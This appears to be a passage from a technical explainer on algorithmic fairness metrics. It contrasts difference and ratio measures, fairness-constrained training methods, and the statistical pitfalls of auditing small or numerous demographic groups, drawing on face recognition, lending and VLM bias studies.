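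Face recognition has this problem. A false match occurs when a system decides that photos of two different people show the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to link two photos of one person. Operators almost always set the system so that false matches are much rarer. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) examines the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which is one minus a weighted sum of the maximum pairwise differences in the two error rates. A score of 1 is perfectly fair.

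Howard and colleagues applied the formula to 126 algorithms, using error rates for eight demographic groups. In one algorithm, false non-match rates ranged from 1.29% to 6.54%, a ratio of about five, while false match rates ranged from 0.001% to 0.05%, a ratio of about fifty. With equal weights, the difference in false match rates makes up only about 1% of the total that the formula subtracts, despite the larger ratio. Over 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1, and Howard and colleagues conclude that the score in practice reflects only false non-matches. For a typical algorithm, differences in false match rates contributed half of the total only when their weight reached 0.99. If the formula used the larger difference instead of a sum, the differences in false match rates would contribute nothing.

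This defect is serious because false matches can get innocent people arrested. Howard and colleagues cite three wrongful arrests reported in the summer of 2020, all of African American men. False matches also have larger relative disparities than missed matches. In a 2019 evaluation, NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that false positive rates often varied across demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table last updated in March 2025, has summary indicators for how each error rate varies by age, sex and race.

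### Gaps and ratios in published results

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed each model 1,505 photographs of adults' faces and asked 69 questions about each, covering hiring, legal and healthcare situations. Of the 38 multiple-choice questions, 32 had an answer the researchers counted as adverse, such as refusing someone an interview, calling them suspicious or describing them as sick. Their "parity gap" is the maximum pairwise difference between groups in the rate of adverse answers.

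Averaged over the models, these gaps ranged from 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the domain and whether the groups were defined by gender, race or age. Khazaie and colleagues then listed four individual results. Their ratio is the highest rate divided by the lowest, so 1 means equality and larger numbers mean more inequality.

| Model and domain | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference | Highest / lowest |
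| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian, 0.1% | Black, 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Women, 0.3% | Men, 1.4% | 1.1 points | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | Women, 0.8% | Men, 3.5% | 2.7 points | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, healthcare | Women, 46.2% | Men, 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

The two measures rank these results in opposite orders. Khazaie and colleagues picked the four results to make this point, so the table doesn't show how common such reversals are, and the figure of 9.0 depends on very few adverse answers. They also decline to convert their average gaps into ratios between groups' rates because, by the identity, a gap of 3.4 points could correspond to almost any ratio unless one also knows the highest rate.

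Neither measure shows how well a model treats people overall. InternVL3 has the worst ratio in the table, but it gave adverse answers about Black people roughly a fiftieth as often as Llama did about women. Llama also assigned a role or status in 99.0% of cases where it couldn't be determined from the photograph. The gap between groups was only 0.7 points, and with rates that high the ratio would also be close to 1. Similarly, Narla found that after a fairness constraint was applied to a lending model, the ratio for low-income borrowers moved from 2.778 to 0.973, close to parity, because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile.

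Reversals also occur between systems that do the same job. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. In one comparison across four ethnic groups, the specialist model FaceLLM-8B had the smallest difference in false match rates, 0.020, while the general-purpose Qwen2-VL-2B had a difference of 0.103. Yet FaceLLM's highest rate was 1.53 times its lowest, compared with 1.35 times for Qwen. These figures imply that the highest false match rate was about 6% for FaceLLM and 40% for Qwen, so Qwen's difference is large mainly because it makes so many false matches.

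An operator can also lower the difference just by making a system stricter. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses census data to study false alerts in a screening system that flags anyone who matches enough attributes. The table compares the groups with the highest and lowest average number of matches.

| Matches needed for an alert | Asian-Pacific Islander men | Black women | Difference | Highest / lowest |
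| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.169 | 0.527 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.022 | 0.321 | 15.5 |
| 7 | 0.077 | 0.001 | 0.076 | 107.1 |

Requiring seven matches instead of three reduces the difference to below 0.1 but raises the ratio from about 4 to over 100. The higher ratio is shaky because the lower rate amounts to about one of the 1,399 Black women in the data. It would still be odd to call the stricter system worse, because it cuts the share of Asian-Pacific Islander men who receive a false alert from 70% to 8%.

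### The case for counting people

The main defence of the difference is that it tracks how many people a disparity affects. If selection means a fraud inspection that takes a day of an innocent person's time, then at rates of 1% and 2% the second group loses ten more days per 1,000 people than the first. The same is true at rates of 50% and 51%. Rates of 10% and 20% have the same ratio as 1% and 2%, but the second group loses 100 more days per 1,000 people. An auditor with a limited budget would have good reason to deal with that disparity first.

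Public health researchers have the same debate. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, note that the absolute difference, combined with group sizes, gives an estimate of the total burden. They also recount a criticism of a list of the ten largest health disparities for US racial and ethnic groups. The list ranked disparities in relative terms and left out deaths from coronary heart disease and stroke, despite their large effect on life expectancy.

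The difference between two groups can shrink while the relative gap grows. In the United States, the Black infant mortality rate exceeded the White rate by 17.1 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1950 and by 9.1 in 1988. Both rates fell, but the White rate fell by a larger percentage, so the relative gap rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. Moonesinghe and Beckles count the smaller difference as progress towards reducing the disparity, but consider the relative measure more useful for judging whether the disparity is on its way to being eliminated.

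As *Race and Mortality Revisited* points out, the difference also has the advantage of being the same size whether one counts selections or rejections. The relative gap is 0.50 for selection rates of 1% and 2%, but 0.01 for the corresponding rejection rates of 99% and 98%. But the difference still changes with how common an outcome is. In the article's hypothetical test, lowering the pass mark shrinks the gap between two groups' pass rates from 17 percentage points to 8, although nobody's ability has changed.

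Ratios can also exaggerate small differences. Error rates of one and two in a million have a relative gap of 0.50, which few people would want to spend money on closing. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) generalizes this objection. If two groups' error rates both shrink towards zero at different speeds, their difference vanishes while their ratio grows without limit. The paper's remedy is a floor below which the ratio is effectively ignored.

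The ratio is still necessary. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of White defendants as high-risk, so a Black defendant who won't reoffend is twice as likely as a White one to get the wrong label. That is a reason to investigate the model, even if few people are mislabeled. According to Öztürk and colleagues, the international standard for measuring demographic differences in biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795-10, calls for both differences and ratios.

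Companies have an obvious motive to prefer whichever number looks smaller. NIST reported that some false match rates were as much as 100 times the baseline. *NIST data and facial recognition* (2020), published by SIA, a security industry trade association, responded that such figures "appear large if considered only in relative terms" and noted that nearly all the country-to-country comparisons outside Somalia had false match rates below 1%. This is a fair point about any single comparison, but a system may make a million comparisons. A rate of 0.5% would then produce 5,000 false matches, while a rate a hundred times lower would produce 50. The difference between those rates is less than 0.005, so anyone who uses it to argue that few people are affected should also say how many comparisons the system makes.

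## Training a model to keep the difference small

Developers can also use the maximum pairwise difference while building a model. A constraint asks for the most accurate model whose difference stays within a tolerance α:

minimize the error rate, subject to max over i, j of |wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ α.

A penalty adds the difference to the quantity that training minimizes:

minimize error rate + λ × max over i, j of |wᵢ − wⱼ|,

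where λ sets how much extra error the developer will accept for a smaller difference.

The measure's blind spots matter more in training than in an audit. An auditor can look at the rates behind a score, but an optimization procedure produces whichever model satisfies the formula most easily, even one that nobody would want.

### Changing the cost of each mistake

Agarwal and colleagues turn training under a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training runs, an approach they call a reduction. For statistical parity, their constraint compares each group's rate with the overall rate, so a tolerance of α/2 keeps the maximum pairwise difference within α.

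1. Give each group two prices, one for a selection rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. (These are Lagrange multipliers.)
2. Use the prices to change the cost of selecting people. Ordinary training charges 1 for every wrong prediction. The reduction also charges λₐ/pₐ − Σλ for selecting a member of group a, where λₐ is the "too high" price minus the "too low" price, pₐ is the group's share of the data, and Σλ is the sum of λₐ over all groups.
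3. Train a classifier on these costs with any standard algorithm that accepts weighted examples.
4. Measure the classifier's selection rates, and raise the price of every limit it breaks.
5. Repeat until neither a new classifier nor new prices would change the result by more than a set amount.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and the model selects too many people from group 1, so that λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0. The penalty for selecting a member of group 1 rises by 0.1/0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the penalty for selecting a member of group 2 falls by 0.1. In the next training run, each repayer in group 1 has a weight of 0.9 and each non-repayer a weight of 1.1. In group 2, repayers have a weight of 1.1 and non-repayers 0.9. If the increase in group 1's penalty exceeds 1, the labels of its repayers flip from "select" to "reject" for training.

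The output is the collection of classifiers from step 3. For each prediction, the software picks one at random, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues accept this because mixing classifiers allows better combinations of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier. They also describe a grid search that returns a single classifier, but it becomes impractical with more than a few groups.

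The method works with almost any learning algorithm. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that Fairlearn's implementation needs only a way to fit the base model and get predictions from it. In tests on four data sets, Agarwal and colleagues found that the reduction and most of the rival methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census data set, where errors rose the most in relative terms.

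### Moving the thresholds afterwards

Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, leaves the trained model alone and changes how its scores become decisions. It starts with a model that estimates each person's probability of being positive. If group membership isn't available at decision time, it also needs a model that estimates membership from the other inputs.

LinearPost then solves a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of giving each prediction to each kind of person. The program minimizes the expected number of errors while keeping the maximum pairwise difference within α. Its solution also supplies a set of weights that adjust the penalty for each prediction for each group.

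For a yes-or-no classifier under statistical parity, LinearPost sets a separate threshold for each group. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule selects anyone whose probability of a positive label is at least 0.5. LinearPost might raise the threshold to 0.6 for a group with a high selection rate and lower it to 0.4 for a group with a low one. If someone's group is unknown, it averages the thresholds, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group. A person with a 75% chance of belonging to the first group and a 25% chance of belonging to the second would have a threshold of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55.

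If the scores are more informative for one group than for another at every threshold, LinearPost adds extra random noise to the better-predicted group's scores to satisfy equalized odds. This makes that group's predictions worse and need not improve the other group's.

Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with several other methods, including reductions. Methods that act during training were sometimes more accurate but usually couldn't make the difference as small as LinearPost could. Accuracy fell faster as the tolerance α approached zero. They attribute this partly to errors in estimating group membership, which reduce accuracy more when α is small.

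### When a smaller difference helps nobody

Suppose a lender approves 40% of one group and 20% of another. Cutting these rates to 10% and 5% shrinks the difference from 0.20 to 0.05, which satisfies the 0.1 convention. The ratio between the rates is still 0.5, and both groups get a quarter of the loans they got before. Rejecting everyone would reduce the difference to zero. As Xian and Zhao note, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer always satisfies their constraint.

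Training can choose such a model even though it also minimizes errors. Suppose there are two equally large groups and a model whose only input is whether each applicant owns a home. In group 1, 40% of applicants own one, compared with 20% in group 2. In both groups, 70% of owners and 20% of other applicants would repay a loan. The most accurate model therefore approves every owner and nobody else.

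If the difference must be at most 0.05, the model can only reduce it by rejecting some owners or approving some non-owners, because it isn't given people's groups. Rejecting half the owners narrows the difference as much as approving half the non-owners, but it affects fewer than half as many people and causes fewer mistakes per person affected. The most accurate model within this limit therefore approves a random quarter of the owners, which gives approval rates of exactly 10% and 5%. The table shows the most accurate model under several requirements.

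| Requirement | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| Difference at most 0.05 | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| Same, but the model knows each person's group | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| Min-max ratio at least 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Difference at most 0.05, and neither rate may fall | 40% | 35% | 41% |

Knowing people's groups keeps group 2 from losing approvals here, because with two groups, both the reduction and LinearPost make selection harder in one group and easier in the other. But group 2 gains no approvals either, and group 1 loses more than a third of its approvals. A ratio constraint does even worse here than a difference constraint. If two rates of zero count as equal, the most accurate way to satisfy the ratio constraint is to reject everyone.

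Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it "levelling down" when a method achieves fairness by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. One of their examples is cancer screening, where a model could close a gap in missed cancers by missing more of them in the group it serves better. They consider possible justifications for levelling down, but conclude that researchers in the field don't do the measurement and reporting needed to support them. They propose a minimum rate constraint instead, which requires every group's rate to reach an acceptable level.

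*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces this complaint to Derek Parfit and other philosophers, who argued that less inequality isn't desirable if the only way to get it is to make the better-off worse off. It proposes keeping the demand for equality but adding a separate floor for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. The bottom row of the table shows the result when the original rates are used as floors. Group 2's approval rate rises to 35%, but 58% of the people approved would default, compared with 30% before. Many of them might have been better off without the loan, so a floor on approvals doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits.

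A floor could instead apply to the true positive rate, which would protect only people who would repay. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes more generally that "levelling up" isn't a single criterion, because it doesn't specify which quantity must exceed the threshold. Someone still has to choose that quantity, just as they have to choose between statistical parity and equalized odds.

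Egalitarians can also reply that equality matters in how people are treated as well as in what they end up with. If a lender wrongs people by treating their group worse than another, ending that wrong may be worth a loss. This is a reasonable defence of some equal outcomes, but it doesn't justify the model with approval rates of 10% and 5%, which still approves one group half as often as the other.

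The objection also depends on what people are being selected for. If the model chooses people for fraud inspections, cutting the rates from 40% and 20% to 10% and 5% means fewer people in both groups are inspected, although more fraud may go undetected. And if a firm has to fill a fixed number of jobs from the same applicants, it can't lower every group's selection rate at once.

### Training on the difference and on the ratio

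Yeh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on COMPAS and LIAR to find out whether it matters which measure training uses. With M for the difference and R for the relative gap, their two loss functions were

difference loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × M

ratio loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × R.

The prediction loss was cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true labels. They tried 100 values of λ, from 0.01 to 1, with 100 random starting points for each. When they plotted R against M for the trained models, the points for both loss functions fell close to the same line.

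Yeh and colleagues use the identity R = M / highest to explain why the two approaches sometimes agree, though they acknowledge that they have no proof. The ratio loss is the difference loss with its fairness term divided by the highest rate, which is similar to using a different λ. This explanation is incomplete because the highest rate changes during training and the ratio loss rewards increasing it.

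They also used a Seldonian algorithm, which is designed to guarantee with high confidence that the model won't violate a constraint. They limited either M or R to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 or 0.025, and ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each setting. This time, limiting the difference and limiting the ratio gave different results, most clearly on COMPAS. With limits on false negative rates, the models trained on the ratio stayed on a straight line, while those trained on the difference had relative gaps that varied widely. With limits on false positive rates, the models trained on the difference were nearly on a line, and those trained on the ratio formed two lines below it.

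Yeh and colleagues explain that the Seldonian algorithm has to work with the expected value of R, which isn't the same as the expected value of M divided by the expected highest rate. For example, suppose M is always 0.1 and the highest rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. The expected value of R is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3, but dividing the expected values gives 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. The divergence may also come partly from using the same limits for both measures, since a limit on R is usually stricter than the same limit on M.

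They take the false positive results as further evidence that training on the ratio forces the difference down. But a point below the line has a smaller R for the same M, so by the identity its highest rate is higher. At any given difference, then, the models trained on the ratio had more false positives in the worst-off group. A penalty on R can encourage this, because R falls when both groups' rates rise by the same amount. The prediction loss discourages such a rise, but it may not be strong enough to prevent it. Other scale-invariant penalties, including one based on the PQ index, can have the same problem.

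### Eight evaluations of one method

Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's tool for setting a threshold for each group after training. The evaluation, published in September 2026, covers eight domains but only seven independent data sources, because the law school and FairGround evaluations use the same data. The base models were logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting (the last two combine many decision trees). Narla applied the statistical parity and equalized odds constraints separately. The table shows the maximum pairwise difference in selection rates before and after the parity constraint.

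| Evaluation | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Income (Folktables) | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Law school | 0.329 → 0.011 | not tested | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Consumer lending | 0.018 → 0.019 | not tested | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Agricultural lending | 0.005 → 0.016 | not tested | 0.009 → 0.031 |
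| FairGround | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
| Healthcare | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Education | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |

The constraint reduced the difference in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. Most of the failures among the 14 come from tiny groups. When groups with fewer than 30 test records are left out, the difference falls in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure is the random forest for education. Narla had chosen its thresholds on the same records used to train it, which the forest had almost memorized. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the difference fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. The same change fixed the random forest for healthcare.

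Narla concludes that developers should check the initial disparity before applying a constraint, because a constraint can create a gap where there was almost none. This is sensible advice, but the evidence on low initial disparities is four cases from two lending data sets, and all four differences were still below 0.04 with the constraint.

For agricultural loans, the gradient boosting model initially predicted default for partnerships 0.653 times as often as for corporations. The constraint moved that ratio to 1.042, close to parity, but the maximum pairwise difference more than tripled. The share of businesses predicted to default also rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, depending on the type of business, although only 5% defaulted. The large number of sound borrowers the model now flags seems more important than whether the gap between groups widened or narrowed. In the law school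 data, by contrast, both measures improved. The gradient boosting model's ratio of minority to majority predicted bar passage rose from 0.643 to 0.957, and the difference fell from 0.351 to 0.030.

The equalized odds constraint also had mixed results. Gradient boosting's equalized odds difference fell from 0.528 to 0.007 for law school, but rose from 0.073 to 0.177 for agricultural lending.

Narla could calculate the loss of accuracy for five evaluations. In FairGround, the parity constraint lowered the accuracy of gradient boosting by 15.9 percentage points and that of the random forest by only 1.0, with nearly the same reduction in the difference. Healthcare models lost between 7.1 and 13.3 points, while COMPAS and income models lost at most 3.5.

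The fairness constraint may not be responsible for all of these drawbacks, as Narla acknowledges. The original models used a standard threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. When 5% of borrowers default, balanced accuracy counts a missed defaulter as heavily as 19 wrongly flagged borrowers, which could by itself explain much of the rise in predicted defaults. To separate the two effects, Narla would have needed models that maximized balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint.

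## Chance differences with small groups and many groups

Most of the cases where Narla's parity constraint failed to shrink a large difference involved groups with fewer than 30 test records. Small groups cause trouble because an auditor has to estimate the true group rates from a sample, and by chance some estimates come out too high and others too low. The maximum pairwise difference is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, so it tends to be too large.

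### A fair model with a score of 0.13

Suppose a model selects people in every group with the same probability, 10%, and the auditor has 100 people from each group. The true maximum pairwise difference is zero. Each estimated rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03.

The estimates behave roughly like independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With two groups, the gap between the estimates has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.03 = 0.042. The average absolute gap is √(2/π), or 0.80, times that standard deviation, or about 0.03.

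With more groups, the auditor can look up the expected range of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten draws, for example, the highest averages 1.54 and the lowest −1.54, so the range averages 3.08. Multiplying the expected range by 0.03 gives the expected difference.

| Groups | Expected range, in standard errors | Expected difference | Difference exceeded in 5% of samples |
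| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.128 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 4.498 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With 50 groups, this perfectly fair model would usually fail the 0.1 convention. Quadrupling the size of every group only halves the expected difference. Reducing it to 0.01 with 50 groups would take about 18,000 people per group.

Whatever the true rates are, the estimated maximum difference is on average at least as large as the true one. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the group with the highest true rate, which on average equals that group's true rate. So the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the highest true rate. By the same argument, the lowest estimate is on average no higher than the lowest true rate.

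The bias is largest when the true rates are close together. If two groups of 100 have true rates of 0.10 and 0.30, chance seldom reverses their order, and the estimated difference averages almost exactly 0.20. Sampling error therefore exaggerates the unfairness of fair models much more than that of very unfair ones. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns that when two versions of a model are compared, the biases in their scores need not cancel. For example, if an update makes a model fairer, the upward bias grows and hides part of the improvement.

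### Other summary measures have the same bias

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways to summarize differences between groups: the highest rate minus the lowest, the highest divided by the lowest, the largest deviation from the average, the mean absolute deviation, the variance, and the generalized entropy index, an inequality measure from economics. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally among 5 to 150 groups, with the groups' true performance spread evenly between some lower limit and 0.9. All six measures were too high on average, including those that use every group's rate.

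The bias grew with the number of groups, partly because the groups also got smaller. Lum and colleagues point out that this can mislead anyone comparing two attributes. If a model's true performance varies equally by age and by language, but there are 15 age groups and 40 languages, the model will tend to look less fair by language.

They chose to correct the variance because its bias has a simple formula:

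expected observed variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. For a group of n people with an observed rate Y, the estimated squared standard error is Y(1 − Y)/n. In the fair model above, the observed variance averages 0.0009 (0.03 squared), so the correction reduces it to about zero.

An auditor also needs an interval around the estimate, and Lum and colleagues found a second problem when the bootstrap is used to compute it. This common method draws many new samples, with replacement, from the original one and recalculates the result each time. Each group's rate in a new sample contains the chance error of the original sample plus that of the redrawing, so its variance is nearly twice that of the original rate. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the variance from both sources.

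The test used 100 simulated groups with an average of 50 people each. In some scenarios every group had a true rate of 0.8, while in others the rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
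| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed a conclusion about a model that Lum and colleagues trained to predict which people in a 1994 US census data set earned over $50,000. Uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's true positive rate varied by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so chance alone could have produced the variation. This doesn't show the model was fair, because some groups were too small to reveal even a large gap. The oldest age group, for example, made up 0.1% of the test data.

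The method corrects the variance but leaves the maximum pairwise difference as biased as before, and the variance doesn't show how far the worst-off group is from the best-off. The method also fails for the smallest groups. A group of one person always has an observed rate of 0 or 1, so the formula gives it a standard error of zero and makes no correction.

### Ratios are less reliable at low rates

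In Yeh and colleagues' identity, the relative gap equals the difference divided by the highest rate. Chance therefore affects ratios strongly when rates are low, because any error in the difference is divided by a small number. The table gives approximate results for a fair model with ten groups of 1,000 people.

| True rate | Expected difference | Typical lowest and highest rates | Min-max ratio |
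| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.476 and 0.524 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.029 | 0.085 and 0.115 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.35 |

At the lowest selection rate, chance affects the difference least and the ratio most. When rates are low, the standard error of a rate, as a fraction of that rate, is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of selections. The precision of a ratio therefore depends on how many people the model selects in each group, so ten selections from a large group give about the same precision as ten from a small one.

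If each group has 100 people and a true selection rate of 1%, any given group has a 37% chance of having no selections. With ten groups, at least one would have none in about 99% of samples, which makes the min-max ratio zero even when the model is perfectly fair.

### Recounting a ratio of nine

Khazaie and colleagues listed a ratio of 9.0 for InternVL3, based on adverse-answer rates of 0.9% for Black faces and 0.1% for Asian faces. Six of the healthcare questions have an adverse answer, so the 171 Asian faces in the test set received 1,026 answers to these questions. One adverse answer would be 0.097% of that total and two would be 0.195%, so the 0.1% rate reflects a single adverse answer. The 353 Black faces received 2,118 answers, about 19 of them adverse.

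These counts give a ratio of 9.2. One more adverse answer about an Asian face would have halved it, and one fewer would have made it infinite.

The usual interval for a ratio works with its logarithm, whose standard error here is

√(1/1 − 1/1,026 + 1/19 − 1/2,118) = 1.03.

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, the single Asian answer. The logarithm of 9.2 is 2.22, so the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 4.23, which corresponds to ratios from 1.2 to 69. An exact method, which suits a count of one better, gives an interval from 1.5 to about 380.

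Both intervals exclude 1, but they assume all the answers are independent. Four of the six questions ask whether the person looks sick, needs immediate attention, is an urgent case or is in pain, so a model that answers "sick" is probably more likely to give the other adverse answers about the same face. If the 19 adverse answers came from only six Black faces, the comparison would be between six faces out of 353 and one out of 171. If the two groups had the same true rate, at least six of those seven faces would be Black about 28% of the time.

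The intervals also don't account for how the researchers chose the comparison. Five racial groups make ten pairs, and this pair has the highest and lowest rates. If the answers were independent and the two rates equal, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.8% of the time. Multiplying by ten to allow for the choice of pair raises this to 8%. The researchers also chose this model and domain from eight models and three domains, which make 336 comparisons when combined with all pairs of gender, racial and age groups.

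Llama's gap of 11.8 points between men and women in the same domain is much more certain, although its ratio is only 1.3. The test set has 855 male and 650 female faces. Even if Llama's six answers about each face were always all adverse or all non-adverse, the gap would be more than four standard errors and would remain significant after a correction for 336 comparisons.

Khazaie and colleagues list the lack of intervals and significance tests as a limitation of their study. The ratio of 9.0 is a good reason to test InternVL3 on more faces, but it is weak evidence that the model treats Black people nine times worse than Asian people.

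### Intervals and significance tests

An auditor's simplest option is to report an uncertainty interval for every group's rate. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness fixes for early warning systems, includes a group of 42 people whose gender was unknown. The original model's true positive rate for them was 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.88. The published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 were actual positives, which explains why the interval is so wide. It is compatible with both a large gap between this group and the others and no gap at all.

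A pass-fail verdict can be arbitrary in such cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports fairness audits that were repeated while changing only how the computer carried out the model's arithmetic. In one set of changes, 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the 0.05 threshold flipped, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a significance test that compares each group's selection rate with the rate for everyone else. The test uses a normal approximation if there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. For smaller groups, it uses a Bayesian method that draws many plausible pairs of rates given the observed counts and reports a violation if the middle 95% of the resulting gaps excludes zero.

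In 20 random splits of COMPAS, a fixed threshold of 0.1 flagged one small group about half the time, depending on who happened to be in the test set. The significance test detected no violation for that group in any split, but this consistency is to be expected from a test that seldom detects anything in small groups.

A group can be too small for a test to show that a model disadvantages it, even if the model rejects every member. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before their test can find a disadvantage. If the model treated the group the same as everyone else, the chance of all 35 being rejected would be 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%.

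Detecting moderate gaps takes far more data. In simulations from *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, a test with 1,000 people per group detected a true equalized odds difference of 0.05 only 15% of the time. The paper gives 8,000 people per group as the size needed for an 80% chance of detection, but its table shows 73% at that size and 88% at 12,000, so the right number is probably closer to 10,000. No subgroup in its benchmark had even 8,000 people.

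### Who has the burden of proof?

A non-significant result can mean that a model is fair or that the sample is too small to show a difference. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to treat this uncertainty when a model must perform at some level c or better for every group. An "optimist" presumes that the model meets this requirement until the data show that it falls short for some group. A "pessimist" presumes that it falls short until the data show that it meets the requirement for every group.

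Suppose c is an accuracy of 0.7 and a group has 20 people. If the observed accuracy is 0.6, the upper limit that Himmelreich and colleagues use is

0.6 + 1.64 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.78,

so the optimist passes the model. The pessimist uses the lower limit, 0.42, and fails it. If the observed accuracy were 0.8 instead, the limits would be 0.65 and 0.95, and both verdicts would stay the same. With so few people, the choice of presumption decides the outcome.

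The optimist's test gives companies an incentive not to collect data on a group, because they can avoid a bad result that way. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this by training models on growing shares of standard fairness data sets. The optimist's score generally rose as the data grew, which they take to mean that the incentive may not be a problem in practice. But more training data also makes a model better. A company that has finished training gets no such benefit from testing more people, so it still has an incentive to test few.

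Allowing a third verdict is better. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* treats a comparison as inconclusive if it had less than an 80% chance of detecting a disparity as large as the tolerance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) similarly recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the data can't confirm a disparity. In its simulations, a method for confirming disparities detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. The drawback is that most small groups may be "unresolved", and someone still has to decide whether to use the model.

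### Testing many groups at once

Ten groups make 45 pairs, and an auditor who tests every pair at the usual 5% level will find at least one "significant" gap in more than half of all samples from a fair model. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each pair is tested at about 0.1%. An auditor who cares only about the maximum can instead compare it with the largest difference that chance is likely to produce, which is 0.13 for ten groups of 100 people with a true rate of 10% (see the first table of this section). With either method, real gaps become harder to detect as the number of groups grows.

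Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use different standards for clearing a group and for flagging one. To clear groups, they compute limits on every group's disparity that all hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. To flag groups, they control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. They use this looser standard for flagging because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate of fairness.

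They applied the second method to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people, using 58 groups formed from race, gender and age. It flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, with the false discovery rate held to 10%. Controlling the false discovery rate finds more of the badly treated groups than a Bonferroni correction would, but it doesn't show which flags are false.

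The first method is difficult to use with small groups. Its limits have to hold for every group, and the simplest version gave useless limits for all but the largest. Cherian and Candès rescaled their method to get usable limits for many smaller groups, but this made the limits for the largest somewhat looser.

### Leaving groups out or pooling their data

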